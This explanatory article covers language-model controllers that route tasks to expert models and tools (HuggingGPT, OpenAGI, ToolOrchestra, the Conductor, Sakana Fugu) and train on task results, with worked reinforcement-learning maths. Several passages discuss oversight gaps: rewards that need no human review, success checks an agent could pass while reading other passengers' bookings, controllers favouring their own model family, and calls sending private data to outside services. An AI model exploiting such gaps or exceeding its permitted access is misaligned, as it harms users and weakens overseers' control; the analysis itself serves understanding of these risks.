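# Language-Model Agents That Route Tasks to Expert Models and Tools and Learn from the Results: Reliability and Oversight

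## What is a language-model controller, and what does it mean for it to learn from its tasks?

A language-model controller is a large language model that manages other software. It takes a request, breaks it into steps, picks a program or another AI model for each step, and combines the outputs into one answer. These systems began to appear in 2023, and almost immediately some researchers tried to make the controller learn from its tasks, so that the result of one task would change how the system handles later ones.

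### The parts and their names

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. An LLM on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software carries out instructions in that text and returns the results to the model, which can use them to produce its next piece of text.

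A *tool* is any outside function that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's booking system. Calls usually go through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests something from another by giving a function's name and inputs. An *expert model* is a model that the controller can call for one kind of work. It may be a small network that removes noise from photographs, or another LLM that is good at code.

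A controller does more than a *router*, which only chooses which model gets the request and plans nothing after that. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system whose controller creates helper agents during the task, separates task orchestration (deciding what to do next and with which context and tools) from model routing (choosing a model to do it at an acceptable balance of performance and cost).

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing its next action, given what it has seen so far. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) write it as π(a | o), the probability of each action a given an observation o. An action can be a reasoning step, a search for information or a call to a tool. A *trajectory* is the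 full record of one attempt at a task, and a *reward* is a number that grades it.

Suppose a user uploads a blurry photograph and asks for a caption in German. The controller might call a deblurring model, pass the sharpened picture to a captioning model, pass the English caption to a translation model, and return the German sentence. The trajectory contains all these calls and outputs. The reward could measure how close the sentence is to an existing good German caption.

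Under Gao and colleagues' definition, an agent's policy depends on both the underlying LLM and its context, meaning the prompt and any stored memory the software adds to it. A developer can therefore change how an agent behaves without changing the model's weights, which causes much of the confusion about "learning" agents.

### From WebGPT to HuggingGPT

Two earlier systems gave language models tools without putting them in charge of other models. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser, which the model operated by writing commands to search, follow a link or quote a passage. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to insert calls to five tools into its own text, using as training examples only calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. In one example, the model is partway through a sentence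 about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test when it calls a calculator, receives 0.29 and writes 29%. In the main tests, Toolformer could make at most one call per input, so it did not have to plan a sequence of calls.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, March 2023) introduced planning. It used ChatGPT as the controller and took its expert models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models with written descriptions of what each one does. In one demonstration, the user asks the system to detect the pose of a person in a picture, make a new picture from that pose and a line of text, and describe the result aloud. The system handles such a request in four stages.

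1. *Task planning.* ChatGPT receives the request with instructions and a few worked examples, and writes a list of subtasks in a fixed format. Each entry gives the subtask's name, a number, its inputs, and the numbers of any subtasks that must finish first. The request above became six subtasks, among them pose detection, image generation, captioning and speech.
2. *Model selection.* Hugging Face has too many models to fit into one prompt. The software keeps those of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads, and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few as a multiple-choice question.
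3. *Task execution.* The software runs the chosen models, in parallel where it can. Image generation has to wait for the detected pose, so the plan contains a placeholder, which the software swaps for the real output once it exists.
4. *Response generation.* ChatGPT receives the plan, the names of the chosen models and their results, and writes the reply.

Human experts judged the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as controller, 91.22% of its plans and 93.89% of its model selections passed their check, but the system resolved only 63.08% of the requests. The experts rated fewer of the plans (78.47%) and selections (84.29%) as rational, which probably explains part of the gap between the pass rates and the share of requests resolved. With Vicuna-13b, a small open model, as controller, the system resolved only 15.64% of the requests.

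HuggingGPT can use a new expert model as soon as someone supplies its description. But none of its four stages uses the outcome of a request to improve the controller, ChatGPT, so it can repeat a planning mistake on later requests. Shen and colleagues listed the system's dependence on the LLM's planning ability first among its limitations.

Some products now use this basic design. *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code's agent teams, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm as systems that coordinate agents and tools during a task. According to the paper, existing controllers still rely largely on hand-written rules and prompts.

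### What OpenAGI added

In April 2023, Ge, Hua and colleagues at Rutgers University proposed in *OpenAGI* to let the controller train on its own results. They first needed tasks that a computer could mark, so they took standard collections of images and texts and damaged them by blurring pictures, adding noise, removing colour, lowering the resolution, or masking a word in a sentence. Because they still had the originals and their labels, they knew what a good answer looked like. The controller had to find a series of expert models that would repair the damage and produce what the task asked for.

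This gave them 185 multi-step tasks. In 117 of them the steps follow one another in a line, while the other 68 need a plan with branches, for instance when the task supplies both a damaged picture and a damaged question about it. Automatic measures then compare output with reference, text against text or image against image. (For pictures that a model generates from a description, the measure is how well picture and words fit.)

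Running the plan and scoring the output catches faults that are not visible in the plan itself. Ge and colleagues describe two plans that use the same four image-repair models in different orders. Both are valid, but one produces an image with visibly more noise and worse colours.

Reinforcement learning from task feedback (RLTF) uses each score as a reward and adjusts the controller's weights so that plans with good results become more likely. The paper that introduced RLTF says it creates a "self-improving AI feedback loop".

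### Task feedback and human ratings

The name plays on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the signal comes from people's opinions of a model's output. WebGPT is an early example of how much work that takes. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person judged which of two answers to the same question was better, based on accuracy, coherence and usefulness. They used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to a question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred those answers to the human demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues argue that imitation alone would not be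 expected to exceed 50%, so the comparisons must have improved the answers.

RLTF uses a calculation in place of RLHF's human raters. Ge and colleagues point out that RLHF depends on the quality of its raters, who need skill and are hard to organise. They say RLTF has the advantage that it "does not require human intervention".

That is true of the training loop but less true of the setup around it. People chose the tasks and the measures, and they wrote the correct plans that the open models trained on before RLTF began. RLTF removes the need for anyone to look at the results between updates.

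A WebGPT rater had to read two answers before a comparison could count, and Nakano and colleagues made the model collect references so that raters could judge accuracy without doing their own research. The reading was slow and expensive, but it also allowed for oversight, because a person might notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure. An automatic score for a German caption measures how close the text is to a reference caption, but not which outside services the controller used, what data it sent them or what the calls cost. Those omissions hardly matter for image models on a university's own machines, but they would matter for a controller with access to a company's customer records.

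Human ratings don't guarantee that a model learns what people want either. WebGPT's training used a reward model in place of the raters, and when Nakano and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, they added a penalty to stop the system from exploiting the reward model's errors. Both methods train a model towards a substitute for what people want. They differ in how often they use a person's judgement, and in whether that person can object to something that was not on the list.

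Ge and colleagues named "human-in-the-loop" agents and "trustworthy" agents as future work, along with agents that would generate their own training tasks. A developer can also combine several kinds of signal. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a small controller on rewards for the quality of the outcome, efficiency and agreement with human preferences.

### Three loops that go by the name of learning

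A developer who says an agent "learns from feedback" can mean at least three things, which call for different kinds of supervision. Gao and colleagues write learning as a function, Π′ = f(Π, τ, r), which takes the agent system Π, a trajectory τ and some feedback r, and returns a changed system Π′. The system consists of its overall layout, the models in it, their context and their tools. The kinds of learning differ in which of these parts change.

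| Loop | What changes | What stays fixed | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying within one task | The working text: error messages, partial results, the current plan | All weights, the tools, any long-term memory | Until the task ends |
| Carrying memory from task to task | A store of notes, past solutions or instructions outside the model | All weights | Until something overwrites or deletes the entry |
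| Changing the controller's weights | The numbers inside the controller | Usually the expert models and the tools | Until further training, or a return to an earlier copy |

Liu and colleagues' controller sets an intermediate goal, plans how to reach it, has the expert models carry out the plan, and checks the results before setting the next goal. It can therefore adjust its next plan if a search returns nothing useful. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats adaptation during a task as one form of self-evolution and learning across tasks as another. Gao and colleagues also cover both forms, but their working definition requires a persistent effect on the policy, which ordinary replanning doesn't have. *EvoTest* (2025) is a borderline case because its agent repeatedly attempts the same task,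 and the system revises the prompt, memory and tool-use routines between attempts.

**Memory.** *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) shows the usual mechanism. The software turns a new task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored experiences with the most similar numbers, and adds those experiences to the prompt. If needed, another LLM first re-ranks them and adapts them to the new situation. Editing the controller's standing instructions has a similar effect. In *AOrchestra*, a model reads past trajectories and proposes changes to the controller's prompt.

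The gains from memory alone can be large. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent worked on tasks governed by about 700 policy documents and was told after each task only whether it was correct. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent that could only search the documents. When the feedback included corrections, the success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the search-only agent. With a stronger model, corrections gave a smaller gain, from 24.8% to 39.7%. One model's notes also helped a different model, so an operator who replaces the LLM with a newer one may keep what the old one stored, including its mistakes.

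**Weights.** In the loop that Ge and colleagues meant, RLTF adjusts the controller's weights and leaves the image and language models it calls unchanged. Liu and colleagues do the same, treating the expert models as part of the environment. This kind of training therefore cannot correct an expert model that makes errors; the controller can at best learn to avoid that model or work around its errors.

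According to *Learning on the Job*, updating a model's weights requires training equipment, risks the loss of older skills, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks each time. Learning through memory avoids the first two problems. It is less clear that it should be exempt from the checks, since changing the memory also changes the policy, and repeated learning can cause gradual harm even when the weights stay fixed.

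Many agents have neither of the lasting loops. *EvoTest* describes most agents of its time as fixed after deployment. The loops can run together, and the table's division between them is not strict, since some methods update weights during a single hard task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared learning in context with learning in weights on four benchmarks. Learning in context gave the largest gain of any single method. Adding weight updates through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task) raised the average further with every context-management method the study tried.

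Experience can also move from one loop into another. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains an agent's stored experience into its weights. Before allowing the stored copy to be deleted, it checks whether deletion is safe by comparing the updated model without that copy to the original model with it.

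## How does a controller choose which model or tool to call?

A controller reads the request and a description of the available models and tools, then writes the names of the ones to call. How well it chooses depends on how well it plans, what it can read about its options, and tendencies left over from its training.

### One request from start to finish

In one of Ge and colleagues' OpenAGI tasks, the controller is given a noisy, blurred, grey photograph and an English question about it, and has to answer in German. The human-written solution uses five models. Based on what each available model does, they are probably the following, though the three image repairs could come in a different order.

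| Step | Expert model | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image denoising | The original photograph | A photograph with less noise |
| 2 | Image deblurring | The result of step 1 | A sharper photograph |
| 3 | Colourisation | The result of step 2 | A colour photograph |
| 4 | Visual question answering | The result of step 3 and the English question | An answer in English |
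| 5 | Machine translation | The result of step 4 | An answer in German |

The photograph and the question are separate branches of the plan that meet at step 4. Here the question is ready to use, so only the photograph needs repair. OpenAGI also has a version in which a word is missing from the question. That version needs a sixth model to fill in the word. This model doesn't use the photograph, so it can run during the repairs.

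Ge and colleagues gave three controllers the request and descriptions of the models. GPT-3.5 produced a sensible plan that included the branches. The small Vicuna-7B used every listed model in its plan, and the even smaller Flan-T5-Large had trouble with the request itself.

The input each model needs determines part of the order. The translator needs an answer to translate, and the question-answering model needs a picture. But the three repair models each take a picture and return one, so they can run in any of six orders, and the order can visibly change the result. Even a good order may not work for every picture. When Ge and colleagues applied one sequence of repairs to images from a different source, it usually got most of the colours wrong and left obvious noise and blur. The controllers in their main tests received only a description of the task, so they could not detect such problems.

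A plan can also run without errors and still give a baseless answer. The colouring model adds plausible colours to a grey picture, but it can't recover the real ones. If the user asks what colour a player's shirt is, the system may answer in correct German with a colour that is only a guess from step 3. A careful person would reply that the photograph doesn't show the colour.

### What the controller reads about its options

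Ge and colleagues measured how much a controller's performance depends on what it is told about the available models. They ran untrained controllers with the task alone, then with a list of model names, and then with full descriptions of what each model does and its input and output types. GPT-4's average score rose from 0.24 with the task alone to 0.33 with the names and 0.37 with the descriptions. The score of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, fell from 0.15 to 0.03 with the names and 0.06 with the descriptions. They think ambiguous details misled the weaker models. The test set held only about 18 tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise.

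The controllers had no list to choose from, so they wrote plans in ordinary prose. One plan advised the user to start by collecting more images. GPT-3.5 then picked out whatever matched a real model and dropped the rest, so the scores depend partly on how well it interpreted these plans.

A controller usually needs more than a tool's name, because it also has to supply the tool's inputs. *ToolOrchestra* follows the common practice of giving each tool an entry in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Each parameter has its own name, description and type, such as text or a number. One tool in the paper is a function called `get_flight_status`. If this function required a flight number and a date, software could reject a call with no date before it reached the airline's system, but it couldn't detect a request for the wrong flight. Expert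 models get the same kind of entry, so the controller calls GPT-5 in much the same way as it looks up a flight.

This works as long as all the entries fit in the prompt. *ToolLLM*, a 2023 project, covered more than 16,000 real-world APIs. At a hundred words each, their descriptions would total 1.6 million words. A catalogue of that size needs a search step that gives the controller a shortlist. The search can compare meanings, like the memory search described earlier, or use a simple rule, such as HuggingGPT's ranking by downloads.

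The search narrows the options before the controller chooses. If the right tool isn't on the shortlist, the controller can't pick it and may have no information that it exists. The shortlist depends on what the software searches for. A user who asks "What does it say on this shirt?" doesn't mention noise, so a search based on those words would probably miss the denoising model. HuggingGPT reduced this problem by planning the subtasks before it looked for models. Ranking by popularity can also fail, because the most downloaded model isn't always the best one for an unusual picture.

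### Constrained decoding

A controller can write the name of a model that doesn't exist, or put two incompatible models in a row. Ge and colleagues prevent both errors with constrained decoding. An LLM writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and for each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would lead to either error before the next token is selected.

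The software stores the model names in a *prefix tree*, in which names that begin the same way share a path until they differ, and uses the tree to determine what the controller can write next. In the paper's example, after writing "Text", the controller can continue only with "Summarization" or "Generation", because only those complete the name of a real model. The controller therefore can't invent a name or add a comment.

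Once the controller has finished a model's name, the software looks up the type of output that model returns and builds a new tree from the models that accept that type, leaving out any already in the plan. For example, after image denoising, which returns an image, the controller can choose deblurring but not text summarisation. For tasks with several inputs, Ge and colleagues adapt beam search, a method that normally keeps several candidate versions of a text and drops the weaker ones. Their version uses each candidate as a branch of the plan for a different input, without ranking them against each other.

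These rules make a plan much more likely to run, but they do little to ensure that it does what the user asked. In the German example, the controller could denoise the photograph, classify it and translate the label. All the types match, but the user gets the German word for an object instead of an answer. The rules also treat English and German as the same type, "text", so they wouldn't stop the controller from translating the question before the question-answering model receives it. And because a model can't appear twice, the controller can't translate a question into English and later translate the answer back.

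The prefix tree also works as a list of permissions. If a model's name isn't in the tree, the controller can't call that model, even if its training rewarded doing so. Ge and colleagues suggest adding ethical constraints to the planning process in a similar way. That would be much harder, since software can check a name exactly, while someone has to interpret an ethical rule.

### A single choice, a written plan or a loop

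RouterDC, a one-shot router, sends each question to the LLM it rates as the best match. A router would need to find a single model that can process the photograph and write the German answer. Many current LLMs can do both, so a router may well be enough for this request.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues compared routers with a controller that writes a whole plan in advance. One router, RouterDC, used an average of 840 tokens per question, compared with 1,820 for the controller, but RouterDC answered fewer questions correctly.

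The Conductor is a controller LLM with 7 billion parameters, developed mainly at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It chooses among seven options built from larger LLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reasoning about the request, it writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists of equal length.

- `model_id` gives the number of the model for each step. In one example, the user wants a program that counts certain sections of a list of numbers, and the Conductor writes `[2, 0]`.
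- `subtasks` gives each model its instructions in plain English. Here model 2 has to develop an efficient method, and model 0 has to write it in Python.
- `access_list` sets which earlier work each model can see. Model 2 gets an empty list. Model 0 gets "all", so it can read the method before it writes the program.

The software sends each subtask to its model in turn, and the last model's output goes straight to the user. Plans had three steps on average. The Conductor typically used one or two steps for multiple-choice knowledge questions and often three or four for hard programming problems.

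The format also allows branches. In an example similar to the German task, a user asks a mathematics question in Chinese. One model translates it into English and another solves the English version, while a third solves the Chinese original. A fourth model compares the two solutions and answers in Chinese. The main version of the Conductor can show a model either all the earlier work or none of it. Nielsen and colleagues also tried letting it choose which earlier steps to show, but found no significant gain.

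Limiting what a model sees can be useful because models can mislead each other. Nielsen and colleagues also tested Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which one model combines the answers from all the models. It did worse than GPT-5 alone on programming problems, which they attribute to the combining model following the mistakes of weaker ones. They chose the combining model at random, which may also explain part of the result.

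A controller that writes its plan in advance can't change it when a step goes badly. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the controller that reads the final answer and either accepts it, by returning three empty lists, or writes a new plan. On one programming benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly poorly, this version moved work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its second plan.

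A controller that works in a loop can react much sooner. On each turn, Orchestrator-8B, the controller in *ToolOrchestra*, reasons, writes a tool call and reads the result, which the software adds to the conversation where a user's message would go. It can take up to 50 turns, and it averaged about eight calls per task in the paper's tests. With the German question, a controller of this kind could try another order of repairs if the first answer made no sense, but it could not correct the guessed shirt colour unless it had some reason to doubt the guess. *ToolOrchestra* tested limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 turns on one benchmark, and scores and costs went up for all the controllers as the limit increased.

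| | One-shot router | Plan written in advance | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | RouterDC | The Conductor | Orchestrator-8B |
| What it decides | Which model gets the request | Models, instructions and access for up to five steps | The next call, for up to 50 turns |
| Can a result change a later choice? | No | Only in the second version, after the whole plan has run | Yes, after every call |
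| What a person could review before anything runs | The chosen model | The whole plan | Only the first call |

The last row matters when a request involves private data. A person can reject a written plan that would send customer records to an outside company before it runs. A controller that chooses calls in a loop might not decide to send them until turn 30, so someone has to check the calls as they happen or block calls to that company from the start.

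### Descriptions based on ten tasks

A tool's developer can usually explain what the tool does, but it is harder to describe what an expert LLM is good at. *ToolOrchestra* uses a second LLM to write this description for the controller. The expert LLM first attempts ten randomly chosen training tasks. The second LLM then bases its description on the tasks, the full record of each attempt and whether it succeeded.

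The paper includes the description of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The description rates the model as advanced in mathematics, strong in biology, solid in physics and engineering, mixed in chemistry, high in logic, uneven in the humanities, and moderate at programming and at calling functions. Unless single tasks covered several areas, most of these nine ratings rest on one or two attempts.

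Even an overall success rate is uncertain after ten tasks. If a model solves eight of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. A controller that sees only the label "strong" can't distinguish a model with a true rate near 49% from one with a rate near 94%.

A wrong description of a model can lead the controller to misroute tasks in two ways. If the description overstates the model's abilities, the controller keeps sending it tasks it can't do. A controller that works in a loop may switch models after an error message or an empty reply, but it has little reason to switch after a confident wrong answer. If the description understates the model's abilities, the controller may never call the model and so never get evidence that it is better than described. Training can correct some of this for models that the controller uses often. For a model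 added later, the description is most of the information the controller has.

*ToolOrchestra* tested Orchestrator-8B with expert models it hadn't seen in training, using descriptions made in the same way, and it still did better than the other controllers in the comparison. So the descriptions seem good enough to help. The paper doesn't report what happens when a description is wrong, whether by accident or because a supplier made it misleading.

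### Biased choices

A controller may also favour certain models regardless of their descriptions. *ToolOrchestra* tested this with two LLMs that had no special training as controllers, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They worked on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and could call GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and two Qwen models. They were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, and Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73%.

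The paper describes two biases, one towards models related to the controller and one towards the strongest model regardless of cost. Its main tests offered a larger choice of models, and the call counts show both patterns in other controllers too. Llama-3.3-70B called a copy of itself 4.8 times per task and GPT-5 only 1.8 times. Claude Opus 4.1 made 6.2 calls per task to GPT-5 and no more than 0.3 to any other model. No Claude model was on the list, so the test couldn't show whether Claude would have favoured its own family.

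Some of these choices may have been reasonable. GPT-5-mini is cheap, and the instructions asked for low cost. Qwen3-8B is weak on its own, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 4.7% to 30.6% when it could call stronger models, though its cost also rose steeply. The evidence against GPT-5's choices is stronger. Its score fell from 35.1% with only basic tools, such as web search, to 21.2% when it could also delegate to other models.

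Nielsen and colleagues found a different pattern when they put GPT-5 in the Conductor's place without any training. GPT-5 relied too much on the weaker open models. For instance, it had one of them check the final answer, which often ruined the formatting. When they cut the list to three strong models, GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark rose from 50.9% to 67.4%. The two papers suggest that untrained controllers often choose badly, but that the direction of the error depends on the prompt and the list of models. Shortening the list may be a simple way to prevent some of these errors.

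The Conductor's prompt refers to the models only as "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on, so that familiar names can't influence its choices. It has to learn from results during training what each numbered model is good at. If an operator later puts a different LLM behind number 2, the Conductor may go on using the new model as if it were the old one. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that can handle models missing from the list, but this is an easier problem than handling a replacement.

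### Sakana's Fugu

In June 2026 Sakana AI turned this research into a commercial product. According to the launch post, *Sakana Fugu* (2026), a customer sends a request to one address, as if to a single model. Fugu, itself an LLM, either answers directly or assembles a team of other models, which can include copies of itself. It handles model selection, delegation, checking and the final answer internally. The design builds on the Conductor and on *TRINITY*, another Sakana system, in which a small controller assigns one of three roles to a model on each turn.

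In its launch post, Sakana AI calls the models behind Fugu "entirely swappable" and says that Fugu can route around a provider that cuts off access. That would help customers who would otherwise depend on one company. But swapping models seems to take work on Sakana's side. The company retrains its controllers as it updates the set of models, according to its *Sakana Fugu* page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

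Customers can exclude particular providers or models for privacy or legal compliance, according to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. The company's list of models limits this option to standard Fugu, while the more powerful Fugu Ultra and the larger Fugu Max use fixed sets of models. This restriction is awkward because the launch post recommends Ultra for hard problems and mentions early users who applied it to cybersecurity analysis and patent research, where confidentiality often matters.

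An exclusion of this kind should give more protection than a preference. Users of *ToolOrchestra* can state preferences in plain language. In one example, an employee with confidential files asks the controller to avoid outside services as far as possible. The controller can still call an outside service, though, and the preference part of its training reward adds credit for using preferred tools but subtracts nothing for using others.

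Callers also seem to learn little about which model did the work. *What Is Fugu Ultra?*, a blog post by WaveSpeedAI, another AI vendor, warns that Ultra doesn't identify which model produced an output, which could be a problem in regulated work or when a customer has to trace an error. Sakana's launch post doesn't mention any record of which model was used, and it presents the hidden complexity as a benefit. If standard Fugu works the same way, a company that has excluded a provider can't tell from the responses whether Fugu still used that provider's models.

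## How is a controller trained on the results of its tasks?

Developers train a controller on finished tasks so that its choices depend less on earlier training and more on what has worked. This is difficult mostly because the score usually arrives only at the end of a task, after many decisions, and partly reflects luck.

### The mathematics of RLTF

In OpenAGI a plan is a sequence of expert models, and each task has 100 damaged samples to run it on. Ge and colleagues use the plan's performance on those samples as its reward, R. RLTF looks for the weights, written Φ, that give the highest expected reward:

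J(Φ) = Σ P(s | Φ) · R(s)

P(s | Φ) is the probability that a controller with weights Φ writes plan s, and the sum covers every plan it could write.

To raise J, training needs its gradient, which describes how J would change with a small change in each weight. The reward itself offers no gradient. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the plan as it was or swaps it for another one, so the score stays flat or jumps. But the probability of writing a plan does change smoothly with the weights. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, therefore takes the gradient of the probability:

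∇J(Φ) = Σ ∇P(s | Φ) · R(s) = E[∇ log P(s | Φ) · R(s)]

The second step uses the fact that ∇P equals P times ∇ log P to turn a sum over all possible plans, which are too many to run, into an average over plans that the controller writes. In practice, the controller writes a plan, the software runs it, and the update makes that plan more likely in proportion to its score.

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. OpenAGI's scores are rarely negative, so almost any plan that the controller tries becomes more likely, including poor ones. Ge and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline b, a moving average of earlier rewards:

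∇J(Φ) ≈ average of ∇ log P(s | Φ) · (R − b)

A plan now becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Subtracting b doesn't bias the result because the probabilities of all plans add up to 1, which makes the updates from a constant reward cancel out on average.

Suppose the controller has only two plans for a task. Plan A scores 0.75, plan B scores 0.55, and the baseline is 0.60. The controller currently picks A with probability 0.40, which it calculates from two numbers called logits, one for each plan.

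- If the controller tries A, the update to A's logit is (1 − 0.40) × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.09.
- If it tries B, the update to A's logit is −0.40 × (0.55 − 0.60) = 0.02. This is also positive, because B did worse than the baseline.

The controller tries A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so the expected gradient on A's logit is 0.40 × 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.048. On B's logit it is −0.048. With a step size of 5, A's logit rises by 0.24 and B's falls by 0.24, which raises the probability of A from 0.40 to about 0.52. (Real training uses much smaller steps.)

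Without the baseline, the two possible updates to A's logit would be 0.45 and −0.22. Their weighted average would still be 0.048, but a controller that tried B first would become more likely to choose B again, even though B is worse.

### Starting from examples

REINFORCE can only strengthen plans that the controller already writes sometimes. Flan-T5-Large, the smallest model in the OpenAGI tests, scored zero overall before training, and a controller whose plans all score zero cannot learn from them. RLTF therefore started from open models already fine-tuned on human-written plans. Ge and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the tasks, about 18, and used constrained decoding.

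Other evidence suggests that this first stage matters a lot. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller that designs a team of LLMs for each task. When reinforcement learning was used without fine-tuning first, the controller's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 49% instead of 84%.

*AOrchestra* used only imitation in its one experiment that changed a model's weights. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from 2,000 records of Gemini-3-Flash acting as controller. After training, it solved more tasks, but it also made 56% more attempts and cost almost twice as much per task. Imitation did not penalize it for spending more. Reinforcement learning can also teach a controller to limit spending, because the reward can include the price of an attempt.

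### GRPO and ToolOrchestra's reward

Ge and colleagues describe their baseline only as an average of earlier rewards, whichever tasks those came from. If it stands at 0.60 and the worst plan for an easy task scores 0.80, that plan still gets a push upwards. GRPO avoids this by having the controller attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. Each attempt τ gets an *advantage*:

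A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*ToolOrchestra* uses these advantages to update Orchestrator-8B. It also limits the size of each change. For every attempt, the software divides its probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and training maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the given range. If ε were 0.2, a good attempt would earn nothing more once it had become 20% more likely, and a bad one would earn nothing more once it had become 20% less likely. One lucky group therefore can't change the controller very much.

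The reward combines several aims. A failed attempt gets zero. For a successful one, the software lists how often the controller called each tool, whether the task succeeded, what it cost and how long it took, with cost and time as negative numbers. It rescales each item within the group:

rescaled value = (value − group minimum) / (group maximum − group minimum)

The cheapest attempt therefore gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. If all attempts tie on an item, they all get 0 for it. The reward is the sum of the rescaled items, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the user cares about that item.

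The table shows an example with a group of four attempts. Success has a weight of 1, cost has a weight of 0.5, and time and particular tools have no weight. In the first case, the attempts that cost $0.10 and $0.30 succeed and the other two fail. In the second case, all four succeed, with the same costs as in the first.

| Cost of the attempt | Rescaled cost | Result, first case | Reward | Advantage | Reward if all succeed | Advantage if all succeed |
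|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1.00 | Failure | 0 | −0.99 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| $0.10 | 0.89 | Success | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| $0.30 | 0.44 | Success | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.22 | −0.35 |
| $0.50 | 0.00 | Failure | 0 | −0.99 | 0 | −1.47 |

In the first case, successes earn more than failures, and the cheaper of the two successes earns somewhat more than the other. The $0.05 failure earns nothing for its low cost, so the controller can't increase its reward by giving up early. But spending $0.50 on a task it is going to fail doesn't reduce its reward either, so the controller doesn't learn from this reward to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

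In the second case, every attempt succeeds, so success no longer distinguishes them. They differ only in cost, and in time and tool preferences if the user gives those any weight. GRPO then stretches these smaller differences to the same scale as before. The $0.50 attempt gets an advantage of −1.47, so training discourages it more strongly when its answer is correct but expensive than when its answer is wrong.

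Suppose the extra money paid for a second model to check the answer. On an easy task the check is probably a waste, and the controller should learn to skip it. But the same weights handle harder tasks, where a check would catch an error. Whether the controller learns to tell the two apart depends on how many harder tasks it is trained on.

The rescaling also discards the absolute size of the differences in cost. Four successful attempts that differ by a tenth of a cent would still get values from 0 to 1. An outlier, in contrast, shrinks the differences between the other attempts. If the most expensive failure in the first case had cost $5.00, the two successes would have earned 1.49 and 1.47, and the controller would have learned almost nothing from one costing three times as much as the other.

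*ToolOrchestra* skips any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, because such a group carries little information. This filter removes groups in which every attempt failed. It would also remove the second case in the table if the user's weight for cost were 0.25 instead of 0.5. It therefore offers some protection against penalising careful work for the sake of trivial savings, but only when the user cares little about cost.

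### Training tasks written by LLMs

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with results that software can check, and few such tasks existed for controllers that call tools. *ToolOrchestra* therefore used LLMs to generate ToolScale, a collection of thousands of such tasks in ten subject areas. For each area, an LLM creates a database and a set of tools. It then proposes user goals and turns them into specific tasks, each with a list of correct function calls. Another LLM makes the tasks harder, for example by adding constraints.

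Automatic filters remove a task if the supposedly correct calls cause an error, if LLMs fail it in all eight attempts, or if an agent can solve it without doing anything. The second filter helps avoid groups in which every attempt fails, but it also means the controller never practises on ToolScale tasks that those LLMs could not solve.

Suppose a task is to move a passenger to a later flight and tell her the new departure time. An attempt counts as a success if it meets three conditions.

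1. The database has the same contents afterwards as it would after the correct calls.
2. The controller mentioned the required information, here the departure time.
3. It worked on all the database entries that the correct solution worked on.

These conditions are stricter than a check of the final message alone, since a controller can't pass by claiming to have changed the booking. But an attempt that also read other passengers' bookings could pass, because reading doesn't change the database and the third condition doesn't forbid extra entries.

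For answers such as names and dates, GPT-5 judges the controller's answer by comparing it with the reference. LLMs also write the user preferences, each as a plain-language sentence with a matching set of weights, and another LLM checks that the sentence and weights agree. The solution treated as correct also comes from an LLM, so the controller is rewarded for copying any error in it that the filters miss.

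*ToolOrchestra* also varies which tools are available and what they cost from one training example to the next. If the prices never changed, the controller could memorise which model to call without reading them.

### Which decision earned the reward?

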